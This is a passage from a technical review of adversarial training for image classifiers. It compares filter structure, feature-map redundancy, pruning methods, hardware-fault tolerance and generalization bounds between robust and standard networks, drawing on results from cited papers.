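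The difference was reversed in the last layers, where most of the standard network's filters looked like slightly different versions of a Gaussian blur, while the robust network's filters had more varied shapes.

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the attack makes the task harder, so training uses capacity that would otherwise go unused. Their earlier survey offers some support. They trained identical networks with identical settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found that sparse filters were more common on CIFAR-10, the easier task. Standard ImageNet models had fewer still. These models also have varied filters but almost no robustness, so good filters alone do not make a model robust.

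Weight decay could also produce part of the difference. The earlier survey attributes the sparse filters in oversized networks to regularization, which shrinks filters that the task doesn't require. Weight decay has less influence relative to the data loss in adversarial training, so some unneeded filters in robust models may stay above the threshold. Training standard models with several strengths of weight decay would test this.

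### Accuracy falls most where filters change least

The table gives average accuracies for the models in the study, along with the filter divergence. The robust accuracies are for ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ε = 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean, standard | Clean, robust | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy | Filter divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 5.3 | 56.7% | 0.55 |
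| CIFAR-100 | 72.7% | 62.2% | 10.5 | 29.0% | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 60.7% | 17.8 | 30.8% | 0.01 |

The loss of clean accuracy more than triples from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, while the difference in filters almost disappears. If the change in filters caused the loss, the two should rise together. But three datasets are too few to establish an inverse relationship, and newer models don't show the same steady increase in lost accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, the average accuracy loss was largest on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it was only about a point larger than on CIFAR-10.

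Bunzel's accuracy loss on ImageNet is about half the 17.8 points in the table, mainly because robust ImageNet models have improved. Their clean accuracy averaged 60.3% for models published in 2020 and 77.4% for those published in 2024. ImageNet models still lose at least as much accuracy as CIFAR-10 models, even though Gavrikov and Keuper found a filter divergence 55 times smaller on ImageNet. This comparison is rough because many of Bunzel's models are too recent to be in the filter study.

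### Other differences between the models

Some of the robust models were trained on additional data, but Gavrikov and Keuper trained the CIFAR standard models without any. More varied data could produce more varied filters even without adversarial training. In Bunzel's more recent sample, about a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used additional data, but only one of the 30 for ImageNet did. Additional data may therefore have inflated the filter differences mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where they were largest.

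The standard CIFAR models were also weak, with average accuracies of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 72.7% on CIFAR-100. The standard models that Bunzel matched to robust ones had median accuracies of 96.0% and 80.75%. The table above therefore probably understates how much accuracy adversarial training loses on both datasets. Weaker training may also have left more filters undeveloped in the standard models, which would exaggerate their contrast with robust models.

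Gavrikov and Keuper replaced their own standard ImageNet models, which performed poorly, with pretrained ones from timm, a public library. Those models were trained with their own recipes, so the pairs may differ in weight decay, training length and data augmentation as well as in adversarial training. The ImageNet models also had only 2.0 million 3×3 filters on average, compared with about 9 million for the CIFAR models, and were trained against a smaller ε. Gavrikov and Keuper think these differences, more than any real similarity, explain the low divergence.

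The study also left out filters of other sizes. ImageNet networks usually have larger filters in the first layer, so it is unknown whether thresholding filters form there. Leaving out these larger filters hardly affects the overall divergence of 0.01, because a layer with three input channels contains few filters. Leaving out 1×1 filters matters more for networks such as ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network that uses many of them.

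Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) later removed the largest of these confounds in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* by comparing fifty models that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and ImageNet training data. They measured each layer's "criticality", which is how much the model's predicted probabilities change when that layer alone is reset to random values. Average criticality rose with the training radius ε for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, which suggests that adversarial training does make more of the network matter to its output. Layers of 1×1 filters also tended to be more critical than layers of 3×3 filters.

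Criticality and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.46 across all fifty models, but only −0.17 without the adversarially trained ones. Gavrikov and colleagues therefore consider a causal link unlikely. The stronger correlation could arise because adversarial training independently raises criticality and lowers accuracy.

Criticality increased mostly in the first half of the network, whereas the filters differed most in the late layers. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also found that early layers matter most for robustness on CIFAR-10. Retraining only the first two modules of a robust network on ordinary images removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. The unusual late-layer filters in robust CIFAR models may therefore contribute little to their robustness. On ImageNet, later modules were more important.

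### Varied filters, redundant feature maps

Varied filters need not produce varied outputs. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, studied feature maps, the images that a network's layers produce. They compared standard and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, mostly with ℓ2 attacks, and measured two things at the end of each block of layers:

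- A feature map is densely active if at least 95% of its values exceed a threshold. Robust networks had more maps that were densely active for every image in the dataset, and the number usually grew with ε.
- An active feature map is redundant if it falls into a cluster with at least one other map, where clusters group maps whose cosine similarity is above 0.95. Robust networks had more redundant maps, especially the larger networks.

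A ReLU has no effect on values that are always positive, so maps that are active everywhere make the network closer to linear. Redundant maps give the next layer fewer distinct signals. Carletti and colleagues conclude that adversarial training lowers a network's effective capacity.

However, the two measurements are related. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all well above zero, even if their patterns are unrelated. For example, the maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 5, 6) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a correlation of 0. Some of the apparent redundancy may therefore result from the dense activity.

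*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence, using a similarity measure that first subtracts each neuron's average. It compares random subsets of neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer with the whole layer. After ℓ2 adversarial training on ImageNet with ε = 3, a random 10% of the neurons had a similarity above 0.9 with the full layer, while the standard network needed many more neurons to reach the same level. Classifiers for other datasets also needed a smaller share of the robust network's neurons than of the standard network's to come close to full accuracy.

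An older study, *One Bit Matters* (2018), reached the opposite conclusion, that the last convolutional layer's feature maps become less redundant as networks become more robust on MNIST and CIFAR. It measured the estimated entropy of compressed feature maps, which falls when maps contain less detail, whether or not they duplicate one another. This makes it weaker evidence about duplication than a direct comparison of maps or neurons.

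Orthogonal filters and redundant feature maps can coexist because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. A filter that copies the centre pixel and one that copies the pixel to its left are orthogonal, but their outputs are the same image shifted by one pixel. Gavrikov and Keuper expected orthogonal filters to give more diverse feature maps, which would be true if the inputs were random noise. None of these studies measured filters and feature-map redundancy in the same networks, so it isn't certain that the two occur together.

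Carletti and colleagues then tested whether the features themselves limit clean accuracy. They froze each robust network except for its final layer, which they retrained from scratch on unaltered images. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining, with attacks at the same ℓ2 radius as in training.

| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 88.34% → 88.78% | 68.30% → 67.16% |
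| | 2 | 64.43% → 72.23% | 33.38% → 20.36% |
| | 4 | 46.54% → 56.48% | 16.26% → 4.87% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 73.16% → 73.19% | 63.41% → 62.31% |
| | 3 | 62.83% → 64.06% | 38.94% → 34.53% |
| | 5 | 56.13% → 58.70% | 27.78% → 22.10% |

The frozen layers still contained useful information that the original final layer had not used, and using it made the network easier to attack. On ImageNet, raising ε from 0.5 to 5 lowered accuracy by 17.0 points, and retraining the final layer recovered only 2.6. If the final layer is linear, the rest of the loss must come from the earlier layers. This is consistent with reduced capacity but doesn't prove it, since training could also have removed useful but fragile features from a network that still had unused capacity.

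### Filter averages and lost accuracy

Wei, Zhao and Li (2023) make the most direct case that changes in filter weights cause the loss of accuracy. In *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, they averaged the weights in each filter of the early layers of CIFAR-10 networks. The averages clustered tightly in robust models and were widely spread in standard ones. The pattern appeared in four architectures, and three methods of robust training gave similar distributions.

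Filters with very different shapes can have the same average, so a tight cluster of averages is consistent with the more varied filters that Gavrikov and Keuper found. The averages might also cluster tightly only because the weights are smaller overall, which makes no difference to the output if batch normalization follows.

Wei and colleagues explain the difference by approximating the adversarial loss for small perturbations:

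$$L_{\text{adv}}\approx L+\alpha\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_*$$

Here α is the importance that training gives to attacked examples, and the last factor is the dual norm of the loss's input gradient. From the same weights, a step of adversarial training differs from a step of standard training by the gradient of this extra term. Wei and colleagues argue that the term makes the model less sensitive to clean inputs as well as to attacks, so a network with fixed weights cannot perform best on both.

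The derivation shows that the two kinds of training give different weights, as almost any change to the loss would. It doesn't show that the filter averages should cluster more tightly, or that this clustering lowers accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also built a network, AW-Net, that estimates whether an image has been attacked and rescales its own filters accordingly. On CIFAR-10, it reached 93.08% clean accuracy and 44.56% under AutoAttack, compared with 90.14% and 46.63% for a wide residual network trained by the same method.

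The paper's own ablations suggest that the rescaled filters were not the main reason for the gain. The table gives the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD attack for several designs.

| Design | Average of clean and PGD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 70.48% |
| Rescaled filters only | 68.03% |
| Separate standard and robust networks, with a detector choosing between them | 71.71% |
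| Full AW-Net, which also mixes two sets of batch normalization | 72.73% |

Rescaling the filters alone made the network worse than an ordinary ResNet-18. Most of the improvement seems to come from detecting attacked images and treating them differently, which two separate networks can do almost as well. The robust accuracy is also uncertain, because an attack designed for AW-Net left its accuracy at 54.07%, higher than the 52.37% under ordinary PGD. The designed attack was probably too weak to be a good test.

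### Vision transformers

The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison is a Swin transformer, with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. Transformers divide an image into patches and combine information from them mainly through attention rather than 3×3 filters, so Gavrikov and Keuper's measures don't apply to them directly.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, studied a transformer before and after what they call adversarial fine-tuning, which meant training it on blurred or noisy images without an attacker searching for the worst change. Fine-tuning on strongly blurred images raised accuracy on blurred test images from 64.9% to 75.3%, with little or no change on clean images. They then compared each image with its blurred copy using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into many features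 with only a few active at once. Fine-tuning barely changed the similarity between the two. They did not compare the weights. Random blur is also much milder than an attack, so a worst-case attack could still change a transformer's features substantially.

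## What happens when weights are removed or disturbed

Pruning permanently sets some of a network's weights to zero, and the remaining accuracy shows whether the network needed them. Counting small weights can't show this, because a weight's size doesn't determine its usefulness. A weight of 0.01 still adds 1 to a unit's output if its input is 100. If two filters with large weights are identical, one can be removed if the next layer doubles the weights on the other's output. Gavrikov and Keuper found that robust image models have fewer near-zero filters than standard ones, but this doesn't show whether the robust models need the extra weights.

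### Two ways to choose the weights

Magnitude pruning assumes that the smallest weights matter least:

1. Train the network, using adversarial training if it has to be robust.
2. Set a chosen share of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest in absolute value.
3. Train the remaining weights further to recover accuracy, which is called fine-tuning.

*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the second step with a search. Each weight gets an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself. If the goal is to remove 95% of the weights, the network makes its predictions using only the 5% in each layer whose scores are largest in absolute value. Gradient descent then adjusts all the scores, including those of the excluded weights, to lower the adversarial loss. The weights themselves stay fixed, so the search changes only which of them the network uses. After 20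 passes through the data, the weights outside the top 5% are permanently removed and fine-tuning begins.

The search almost always removed the smallest weights, but it kept some fairly small ones and dropped some large ones. Size is still a useful guide, since the search gave worse networks than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity when its scores started at random values.

### Sparsity costs robust networks more

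Sehwag and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 75% of their weights missing. With standard training, the sparse network kept 92% of the full network's clean accuracy. With ℓ∞ adversarial training, it kept 79% of the full network's robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 74% at ε = 8/255. These results compare clean accuracy with robust accuracy, which could simply be more sensitive to missing weights.

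Their results for pruning after training allow a fairer comparison. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, lost on CIFAR-10. Before pruning, the network with standard training had 95.1% clean accuracy, and the one with adversarial training at ε = 8/255 had 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy.

| Method | Weights removed | Clean accuracy lost, standard | Clean accuracy lost, adversarial | Robust accuracy lost, adversarial |
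|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 95% | 1.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Magnitude | 99% | 9.0 | 19.5 | 17.8 |
| Learned | 95% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Learned | 99% | 4.7 | 9.5 | 10.2 |

The adversarially trained network lost more clean accuracy than the standard network in every row, and a wide residual network showed the same pattern. The size of the difference depends on whether the rise in error is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting error, because the adversarially trained network made more errors before pruning. When learned pruning removed 99% of the weights, the standard network's clean error nearly doubled, from 4.9% to 9.6%, while the adversarially trained network's rose by about half, from 17.3% to 26.8%. At 95%, the adversarially trained network's error rose more by both measures.

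Sehwag and colleagues also ran the search on a standard VGG-16 that had 0% robust accuracy. Using the adversarial loss, they found a subnetwork with half of the network's weights that reached 43.5% robust accuracy without fine-tuning. A standard network can therefore already contain most of what a robust one needs, and removing the right weights can provide much of the robustness that adversarial training would.

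### Training wide and pruning afterwards

To get a small, robust network, one can prune a larger one or train a small one from the start. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared these approaches in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* They pruned whole filters during adversarial training, using an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first trains the weights with a penalty for differing from a sparse copy of them, and the second updates the copy by keeping only the filters with the largest norms.

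The table compares small networks trained from scratch with networks that started four times as wide and were pruned to the same size. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. A width of 16 corresponds to an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Final network | Trained from scratch | Pruned from four times the width |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 1 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 96.22% / 89.41% |
| MNIST, width 2 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 98.31% / 93.93% |
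| CIFAR-10 ResNet, width 1 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.36% / 37.78% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, width 2 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 73.36% / 43.17% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, width 4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |

The MNIST network of width 1 is the same size as the smallest one that Mądry and colleagues trained, which predicted the same digit for every image. The pruned version is robust, so robust weights exist at this size and adversarial training must have failed to find them. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the starting weights, each with ten random seeds, and training from scratch almost always stalled at the same poor solution. These results suggest that filters may help during training even if the finished network doesn't use them, as with 29 of the 32 first-layer filters in Mądry and colleagues' larger network.

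On CIFAR-10, the advantage of pruning is much smaller and mostly shrinks as the final network gets wider. Sehwag and colleagues saw a similar pattern in VGG-16, where learned pruning beat sparse training from scratch by 3.9 points of robust accuracy with 90% of the weights removed and by 17.1 points with 99% removed.

### Sparse training and robust overfitting

So far, sparsity has only lowered accuracy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, found that it can also help, because adversarially trained networks overfit so badly late in training. They studied two ways of training with few weights:

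- Robust Bird trains a network on unaltered images for a few passes and notes which weights are largest after each one. Once this set stops changing much, it removes the other weights and starts adversarial training.
- Flying Bird starts adversarial training with a random set of connections. Every 2,000 steps, it removes the smallest weights and restores the same number of missing ones, choosing those with the largest gradients. Flying Bird+ also removes more weights when the robust generalization gap keeps growing, and restores more when the validation loss stops improving.

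The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity. The small dense network has about as many weights as the sparse networks but no missing connections.

| Network | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Robust generalization gap (points) | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 | 83.38% |
| Small dense | 46.81% | 45.48% | 13.86 | 78.54% |
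| Random pruning | 47.09% | 44.97% | 15.11 | 78.77% |
| Robust Bird | 49.09% | 46.56% | 16.62 | 80.93% |
| Flying Bird+ | 50.88% | 49.27% | 15.16 | 82.65% |

Any large cut in the number of weights shrank the gap, and the small dense network had the smallest gap. The choice of connections mattered more for accuracy than for the gap, and Flying Bird+ was much more accurate than random pruning.

The gap shrank by 23.7 points, mostly because the Flying Bird+ network fit the training images less well. Judging from the figures, it ended with about 64% robust accuracy on those images, compared with about 82% for the full network. That difference accounts for 18 points of the shrinkage, and better test accuracy accounts for the other 5.7.

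Stopping training early gives the full network a similar benefit. Its best robust accuracy is 51.10%, slightly above the sparse network's 50.88%, although Flying Bird+ beat the full network by 0.6 points at 80% sparsity. Sparsity therefore protects against overfitting more than it raises the best robustness a network can reach. This helps reconcile the result with the losses that Sehwag and colleagues found, because their CIFAR-10 networks were trained on 500,000 additional images, which probably left less overfitting for sparsity to prevent.

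### What held up under stronger attacks

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack. Where usable code was available, it re-tested the methods on common architectures, using AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

The original papers usually overestimated robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, by roughly 2 to 6 points. Stronger attacks also lower the accuracy of full networks, so the overestimate doesn't mean that pruned networks only seem robust. In Sehwag and colleagues' own test, switching to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 3.6 points for the full VGG-16 and by about the same amount for a version with 95% of its weights removed.

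Flying Bird remained one of the best methods. Only it and HARP, which learns how many weights each layer should keep, exceeded 40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 99% of the weights removed. Piras and colleagues attribute both methods' success to removing different shares of the weights from different layers. Magnitude pruning also improved when a formula that takes little compute set the share for each layer. With 99% of the weights removed, this raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 30.04% to 36.98%, higher than several more complicated methods. Sehwag and colleagues had removed the same share from every layer, so their experiments probably exaggerate how much robust networks need their weights.

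HARP's results are the clearest evidence on whether a shortage of weights limits clean accuracy. After it removed 99% of an adversarially trained ResNet-18's weights and fine-tuned the rest, clean accuracy rose from 81.30% to 83.11%, while robust accuracy fell from 49.48% to 45.50%. On VGG-16, clean accuracy fell by only 0.76 points. These networks clearly had enough weights for their level of clean accuracy, so a shortage of weights is unlikely to have kept it near 80%. But in Ye and colleagues' experiments, wider networks reached higher clean accuracy under adversarial training, perhaps because they are easier to train.

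The benchmark did not include standard networks or measure the robust generalization gap, so it did not test whether pruning hurts robust networks more than standard ones or whether sparse training reduces overfitting.

### Random faults

Unlike pruning, a hardware fault removes weights without selecting them or letting the others adjust. Some chips store weights in physical components that can get stuck at zero. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) simulated such faults in a small convolutional network for MNIST. They trained the network with and without ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.3, pruned some of the adversarially trained versions, and then set randomly chosen weights to zero in steps, without retraining.

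Adversarially trained networks began losing clean accuracy at lower fault rates than standard ones, and the difference became clear once more than 20% of the weights had failed. Tsai and colleagues (2021) had also found that adversarial training made fully connected networks more sensitive to changes in their weights.

Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training creates a decision boundary that is easily damaged, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation comes from the thresholding filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. That network depended on three first-layer weights, and if 40% of weights fail at random, the chance that all three survive is 0.6³, or about 22%. If the networks in the fault study also relied on a few crucial weights, their accuracy would depend heavily on which weights failed. Accuracy did vary widely at a 40% fault rate, where unpruned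 robust networks averaged 70.4% clean accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

The results vary too much to support strong conclusions about pruning. At the same fault rate, clean accuracy averaged 93.6% for networks with 40% of their weights pruned and 72.4% for those with 80% pruned, but there was no steady trend. The fault rate is also a share of the weights that remain, so a heavily pruned network lost far fewer weights to faults.

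Networks with 80% of their weights pruned still had 98.3% clean accuracy after retraining, while unpruned networks with 80% random faults had about 12%. A network that is very sensitive to random faults can therefore still work without most of its weights after pruning and retraining.

### Flat loss and the robust generalization gap

Small changes to the weights relate to a different problem, the gap between training and test accuracy. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) moved the weights away from their trained values in a random direction, generated new attacks against each altered network, and plotted how quickly the adversarial loss rose. A slow rise means the loss is flat around the trained weights.

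In ordinary adversarial training, the loss stayed fairly flat while the robust generalization gap was small, then became sharper as the gap grew. The same thing happened with other learning-rate schedules, architectures, datasets and ℓ2 attacks. But both changes tend to follow a cut in the learning rate, so the correlation alone doesn't show that sharpness causes the gap.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks to have a flat loss. If ρ(w) is the adversarial loss with weights w, their method solves

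$$\min_w\;\max_v\;\rho(w+v)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|w_l\|\ \text{in every layer } l$$

Each training step first attacks the images, then moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. It computes the gradient at these disturbed weights, then uses it to update the original weights. With γ = 0.005, the disturbance in each layer is at most half a percent of that layer's norm.

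This small change nearly eliminated robust overfitting in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With ordinary ℓ∞ training, robust accuracy fell from 52.79% at its best to 44.44% at the end. With disturbed weights, it fell only from 55.39% to 54.73%. The flatter model was less accurate on ordinary images, with a clean accuracy of 82.00% at the best checkpoint, compared with 85.57% for ordinary training. But disturbing the weights raised clean accuracy slightly under ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10 and by 1.7 points under ℓ∞ training on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

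The theoretical support comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the bound is tighter when disturbing the weights raises the loss less, but that rescaling the weights can make the loss arbitrarily sharp without harming generalization. Limiting the disturbance relative to each layer's norm removes part of this problem, because the limit then scales with the layer's weights.

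Chen and colleagues found that Flying Bird networks also had a flatter loss than full networks, which may be part of the reason they overfit less. But the evidence comes from plots of a few networks, and removing weights could both flatten the loss and reduce overfitting without one causing the other.

Flatness in this sense has little to do with whether a network survives hardware faults. If 40% of a layer's weights fail at random, the layer typically changes by about 63% of its norm (the square root of 0.4). That is over a hundred times the disturbance that Wu and colleagues used.

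### Concentrated updates in a vision transformer

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured which weights get the largest gradients during adversarial training. They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, continued with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and added up the absolute value of each weight's gradient. The 5% of parameters with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total. In a ResNet-50, the share was 43.15%.

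These parameters were essential to the finished model. Setting them to zero cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Setting a random 5% of parameters to zero left robust accuracy at 39.48% and clean accuracy at 81.83%.

Wang and colleagues then trained only about 5% of the weights, chosen by their gradients during one pass of adversarial training, and kept the rest fixed. Robust accuracy under PGD was 44.41%, slightly better than the 43.60% from training every weight, but clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. The smaller transformer and a Swin transformer also had lower clean accuracy than with full training, and were slightly less robust. Training the other weights therefore adds little robustness but helps preserve clean accuracy.

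A sparse update does not imply that the resulting model has sparse weights. Suppose a model starts with weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, 0.6) and training changes only the third, to 0.5. Three of the four entries in the update are zero, but none of the final weights are. Likewise, the 95% of the transformer's weights that stay fixed keep their values from the original training rather than becoming zero.

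A large gradient means that a small change in the weight would have a large effect on the loss, but the weight itself doesn't have to be large. Only 5.27% of the weights in the top 5% by gradient were also among the 5% that were largest before adversarial training, about what would be expected by chance.

Even the updates may be less concentrated than the gradients. Gradients of +1 and −1 on successive steps add 2 to a weight's total gradient magnitude, but the resulting updates roughly cancel. The set of high-gradient weights also shifted during training, and after ten passes it included only about 56% of the weights originally selected. There is no comparable figure for fine-tuning on unaltered images, so the 67.7% can't show whether adversarial training concentrates gradients more than standard training does.

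## Weight norms in 88 VGG networks

Pruning shows whether a network needs all its weights, but their size may also matter. When weights are large, small differences between inputs can change the network's output sharply. This helps the network memorize training images and may make it less accurate on new ones. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that larger weights explain the accuracy lost in adversarial training. They proved a bound on the robust generalization gap that grows with the weights' norms. They then trained 88 VGG networks and found larger norms after adversarial training than after standard training.

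### Complexity as the ability to fit noise

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Flip a coin for each of the n training examples, and write σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then search the class for the model whose losses best match the coins, with high losses on heads and low losses on tails. The complexity is the average quality of the best match, where h(xᵢ, yᵢ) is a model's loss on example i:

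$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

A class with a single model has a complexity of 0 because its losses match the coins only by chance. If losses range from 0 to 1 and the class can produce any combination of them, the complexity is ½.

For losses in that range, every model in the class satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

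$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+2\mathcal R+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the last term is below 0.02, so the bound's usefulness depends on the complexity. Replacing each loss with the worst loss an attacker can cause gives the adversarial Rademacher complexity, which limits the robust gap in the same way.

Researchers had bounded this quantity for linear models and two-layer networks, but not for deeper ones. The usual proofs go through a network one layer at a time and treat the inputs to each layer as fixed. Under attack, those inputs change because the worst perturbation depends on the weights of every layer, including later ones.

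Xiao and colleagues solved this problem by comparing two networks at a shared input. Suppose the worst-case losses of two networks on the same image are 0.9 and 0.6, at different perturbations. At the first network's worst perturbation, the second network's loss is at most 0.6, so the losses differ by at least 0.3. In general, two networks' worst-case losses differ by no more than their ordinary losses do at one of the two perturbed images. Networks with similar weights have similar losses at any shared input, so their worst-case losses are similar too.

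The rest of the proof counts how many settings of the weights it takes to have one close to every network in the class. Allowing larger weights raises the count. Large norms in the other layers also amplify any small change in one layer, and for this reason the norms multiply. Up to a constant, the bound for a network with l layers is

$$\underbrace{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}}{\sqrt n}}_{C}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\frac{\|W_1\|_F\cdots\|W_l\|_F}{\gamma}}_{W}$$

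Here B is the largest norm of any training input, h is now the width of the widest layer (counting the input as a layer), and γ is the margin. This form of the bound applies to ℓ2 attacks. For ℓ∞ attacks, it has an extra factor of √d, where d is the number of values in an input. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR images. A second version of the bound avoids it by replacing each Frobenius norm with the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix.

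Xiao and colleagues also proved that, for some activation function and dataset, the complexity is at least proportional to (B + ε) times the product of the norms, divided by √n. This lower bound means that no proof can remove the product for all networks and datasets at once.

### Larger norms and smaller margins

VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. Xiao and colleagues trained versions with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training lasted 200 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 100, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Weight decay was usually 0.0005. The ℓ∞ attack had a radius of 8/255 and took 20 PGD steps during training and 40 during testing.

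On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms was larger after adversarial training. The product of the largest row sums, which Xiao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, was also larger. The CIFAR-100 networks reached only about 20% robust accuracy after adversarial training on all 50,000 images, and Xiao and colleagues consider them a weak basis for studying trends in the norms.

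The bound uses the product of the norms divided by the margin, so larger outputs alone don't change it. The main chart of the norms doesn't show whether they were divided by the margin, but the appendix has separate plots of the product, the margin and the ratio. The product is larger for adversarially trained networks even before the division. Their margins are smaller, so dividing widens the difference, though Xiao and colleagues call the margin's contribution modest.

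Xiao and colleagues define γ as the margin that 95% of training examples exceed. They measure it on clean images for standard networks and on attacked images for adversarially trained ones. An attack can only lower an image's margin, so part of the difference in γ between the two kinds of network comes from how it is defined.

Batch normalization would be a larger problem, because increasing the weights before a normalization layer would raise the ratio without changing the network's output or margin. VGG networks for CIFAR often include batch normalization, but the networks in the theorem do not. If these networks used it, much of the difference in norms could reflect the balance between gradients and weight decay during training rather than a difference in the learned functions.

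### The gaps in VGG-19

The table gives the errors of two 19-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Standard | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

Both networks classify every clean training image correctly, so the 15.9-point drop in accuracy comes entirely from worse generalization. The adversarially trained network had enough capacity to fit the clean and attacked versions of almost every training image.

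But these networks are unusual. Bunzel's comparison found an average accuracy drop of 7.59 points for ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, less than half as much. The ResNet-18 that Chen and colleagues trained without pruning ended with about 82% robust accuracy on its training images, compared with 99.98% here. Many researchers also stop training early to avoid robust overfitting, which leaves a smaller gap and a higher training error. An explanation based on generalization gaps therefore fits the VGG networks better than most published models.

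### Splitting the gaps into two factors

Xiao and colleagues explain the gaps by treating each as proportional to C × W, where C depends on the attack and the architecture, and W depends on the trained weights. They attribute the rise in the clean gap from 10.45 to 26.34 points to the adversarially trained network's larger W, since C is the same for both clean gaps. That network's robust gap is 58.90 points, which they attribute to a larger C because W is unchanged. They conclude that the part due to C is unavoidable, but better training methods might reduce the part due to W.

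This argument uses an upper bound as if it were an estimate. The bounds for the CIFAR-10 networks exceed 10⁹, although a gap in error can't exceed 1. If two networks had bounds of 10⁹ and 3 × 10⁹, either network could have the larger gap without contradicting the theorem. Xiao and colleagues say that the size of the bounds is the main limitation, and that norm-based bounds for standard training have the same problem.

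The measured gaps don't provide a test of the split either. If gaps were proportional to C × W, the robust gap of the standard network would be 10.45 × 58.90/26.34, or about 23 points, but it is 0. Xiao and colleagues exclude this case because a network that misclassifies every attacked training image can't do worse on test images. That is reasonable, but only three gaps remain, and the two adjustable ratios could be chosen to fit any three gaps.

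The ratio the bounds give between the two Cs depends on how the bounds were proved. For standard training, Xiao and colleagues use an older bound in which C is B√l/√n, with no factor for width. Taken literally, their formulas make C more than 5,000 times larger under attack for a 19-layer network with 3,072 inputs. Almost all of that comes from the width, which has nothing to do with the attack. Using the new bound for both cases, with ε = 0 for clean images, gives a ratio of only (B + ε)/B. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, that is about 1.03, whereas the robust gap was 2.2 times the clean gap.

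PAC-Bayes bounds, a different family, give the same small ratio. *S2O* lists a standard bound and a robust one that are identical except that the robust one replaces B with B + ε. The attack's direct effect on these formulas is therefore far too small to explain the robust gap.

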